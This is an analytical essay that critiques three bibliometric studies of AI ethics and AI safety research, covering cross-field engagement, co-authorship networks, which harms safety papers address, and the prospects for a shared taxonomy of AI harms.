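Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but their scores cannot show whether a paper's silence was deliberate. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. A researcher who wants an image classifier to cope with blurred photographs has no particular reason to mention a dispute about extinction. The 95.4 per cent figure shows how little researchers discuss the other field, not how many oppose it. Open hostility was rare, appearing in 1.5 per cent of ethics papers and 0.3 per cent of safety papers. The sample did not include social media or the forums where many safety researchers write.

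The counts also depend on the language model's scoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three smaller groups. Agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. They then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when they found the explanations justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The lower figures are a better guide to reliability because the higher ones came after the human judges had read the model's explanations.

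They checked only 100 of the roughly 3,370 papers in the disengaged group. If 3 per cent of that group were misclassified, the number of papers that engage with the other field would rise from 163 to about 264, but more than 92 per cent of all the papers would still be disengaged. The finding that most papers do not engage with the other field is therefore much more secure than the figures of 59 and 32.

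### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers, selected those containing at least one keyword from their safety and ethics lists, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. They labelled an author as safety or ethics if all the keywords in that person's papers came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

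Because 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed, the two communities seem less closed than the figure of 83.1 per cent for collaborations within one field suggests. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, so it probably leaves out most collaborations that involve mixed authors. However, the keywords may exaggerate the mixing, since one mention of misinformation could be enough to class a safety researcher as mixed.

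The gap between the two fields is smaller when measured by the distance between authors. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. The figure was 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, so the fields are more separated than chance would produce. But such a chain connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were no closer to one another than to safety researchers. With chains of up to seven co-authorships, the difference between same-field and cross-field pairs was about one percentage point and was not statistically significant.

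Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. With randomly shuffled labels the figure was 86.4 per cent, so most of this concentration has little to do with the dispute. A few prolific authors would connect almost any two groups in the network. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship does not show whether people read or use each other's work.

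### Which harms the safety papers name

Silva used language models to classify titles and abstracts from ten machine learning, language processing and ethics conferences. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Interpretability, red-teaming (testing models by attacking them) and alignment training made up 72 per cent of the safety research.

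Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the catastrophic risks that companies use to justify their safety frameworks: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous capabilities, 2 on controlling AI systems that may resist, and 1 on biological risk. Another 28 were about governance and policy. Silva is surprised that a movement so concerned with catastrophe publishes so little about it.

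The figure is low partly because of how Silva counted. Silva assigned each paper one main subject, so the 28 do not include 113 papers on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, although many of those researchers presumably want to prevent loss of control. The sample also excludes preprints and company reports, so it would miss system cards, where companies publish many of their tests for weapons knowledge. The count cannot show how much research on catastrophe exists, but it suggests that little of the direct evidence has been peer reviewed at the leading conferences, which matters to anyone filling in a category for catastrophic risk.

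Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities, whereas 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers (1.8 per cent) did. At that rate, about 40 safety papers would have named them, so chance does not plausibly explain the absence. Silva's definitions partly explain it, because they assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics. Silva acknowledges this and therefore also examined the words researchers used, regardless of field. Only three of the 254 papers about race described racial harm in safety terms.

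Silva's second language model agreed closely with the first (kappa 0.91) on whether an abstract named Black communities. But the study covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a safety paper that reported results for Black users only in its body. The counts show what researchers presented as their subject, but not their motives or whom their work eventually protects.

A further comparison gives some support to the complaint that safety research defines harm by what a model does. Safety researchers most often wrote about attacks, outputs and jailbreaks, whereas ethics researchers wrote about bias, fairness and groups. About 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. But the gap is partly a result of Silva's coding rules, which do not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. An abstract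 about preventing an epidemic might therefore be counted as not mentioning such harm.

Silva's data also bear on the distraction argument, because they show that safety research did not replace ethics research at these conferences. While safety research grew, ethics research increased from 318 papers to 1,213 and stayed at about 5 to 7 per cent of all papers. Papers about race increased from 17 to 69. At the machine learning and language processing conferences alone, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2 per cent of papers by 2025, and the counts don't show how much it would have grown if safety had remained a small field.

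The studies differ on which papers count as safety research. Silva found 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and classed only 27 per cent of them the same way. Roytburg and Miller include research on making ordinary models robust, but Silva counts most of that as reliability. Roytburg and Miller's broader definition makes safety a large field in which catastrophe is a minor subject, while Silva's makes it a smaller field that concentrates on the most capable models. The share of safety research therefore cannot be compared between studies without checking how each defines it.

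### Shared problems and a shared taxonomy

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study opaque AI systems, unreliable benchmarks, poorly documented training data, weak governance and malicious use. Most of these are causes of harm rather than kinds of harm. A taxonomy that lists causes separately from harms could therefore use the same causes for both fields, even if each field kept its own list of harms.

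Invalid tests are a good example. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a complaint in an ethics paper that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure. They also cite a finding in a safety paper that a method meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead detect whether the sentence contains a "not". An invalid test could lead an employer to buy a discriminatory hiring model or a developer to release a deceptive agent. These harms are very different, but an entry reading "the test did not measure what its users thought" would point both organisations to the same remedy.

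Another shared problem is that a measure against one harm can cause a different one. Silva cites studies in which toxic-language filters and safety training harmed speakers of African American English. Suppose a filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless messages in standard English and 4 per cent in African American English. A safety team that counted only blocked attacks would miss this disparity, and an ethics team that saw only the disparity might want to remove the filter without knowing what it prevents. A shared record could link the quality-of-service harm to the weapons hazard, so that both teams could look for a filter with fewer errors.

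Both fields have paid the least attention to what happens when many AI systems act at once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on this problem among those that engaged with the other field. Safety researchers worry that agents that are safe on their own may be dangerous together, as the attack on Hugging Face suggested. An ethics researcher might worry about fifty employers buying the same hiring model, because an applicant it misjudges would lose fifty chances of a job instead of one. A classification scheme with a field for harm caused by several systems together would suit both cases, but few existing schemes have one.

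Some companies already combine the two concerns. Silva notes that NVIDIA's framework for advanced AI includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review any finding of it. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Discrimination can therefore fit into a frontier safety framework, but including a risk doesn't guarantee managing it well, since Cohere had the lowest score in the 2025 comparison of such frameworks.

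The two fields will agree more easily on shared causes than on shared priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another language model to record what the 163 papers that engaged with the other field said about particular risks and remedies. The researchers who wrote these papers endorsed about 71 per cent of those risks and remedies, accepted another 26 per cent with conditions, and rejected about 1 per cent. Nobody independently checked the model's coding, and researchers who discuss the other field may be unusually willing to agree with it.

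The conditions can conceal a serious disagreement. Both fields have reason to care whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model independently. Publishing them makes it harder for a few companies to control AI, but it also makes it easier for a terrorist to remove a model's safeguards. A taxonomy can list both dangers, but a government deciding whether to allow publication must still weigh one against the other.
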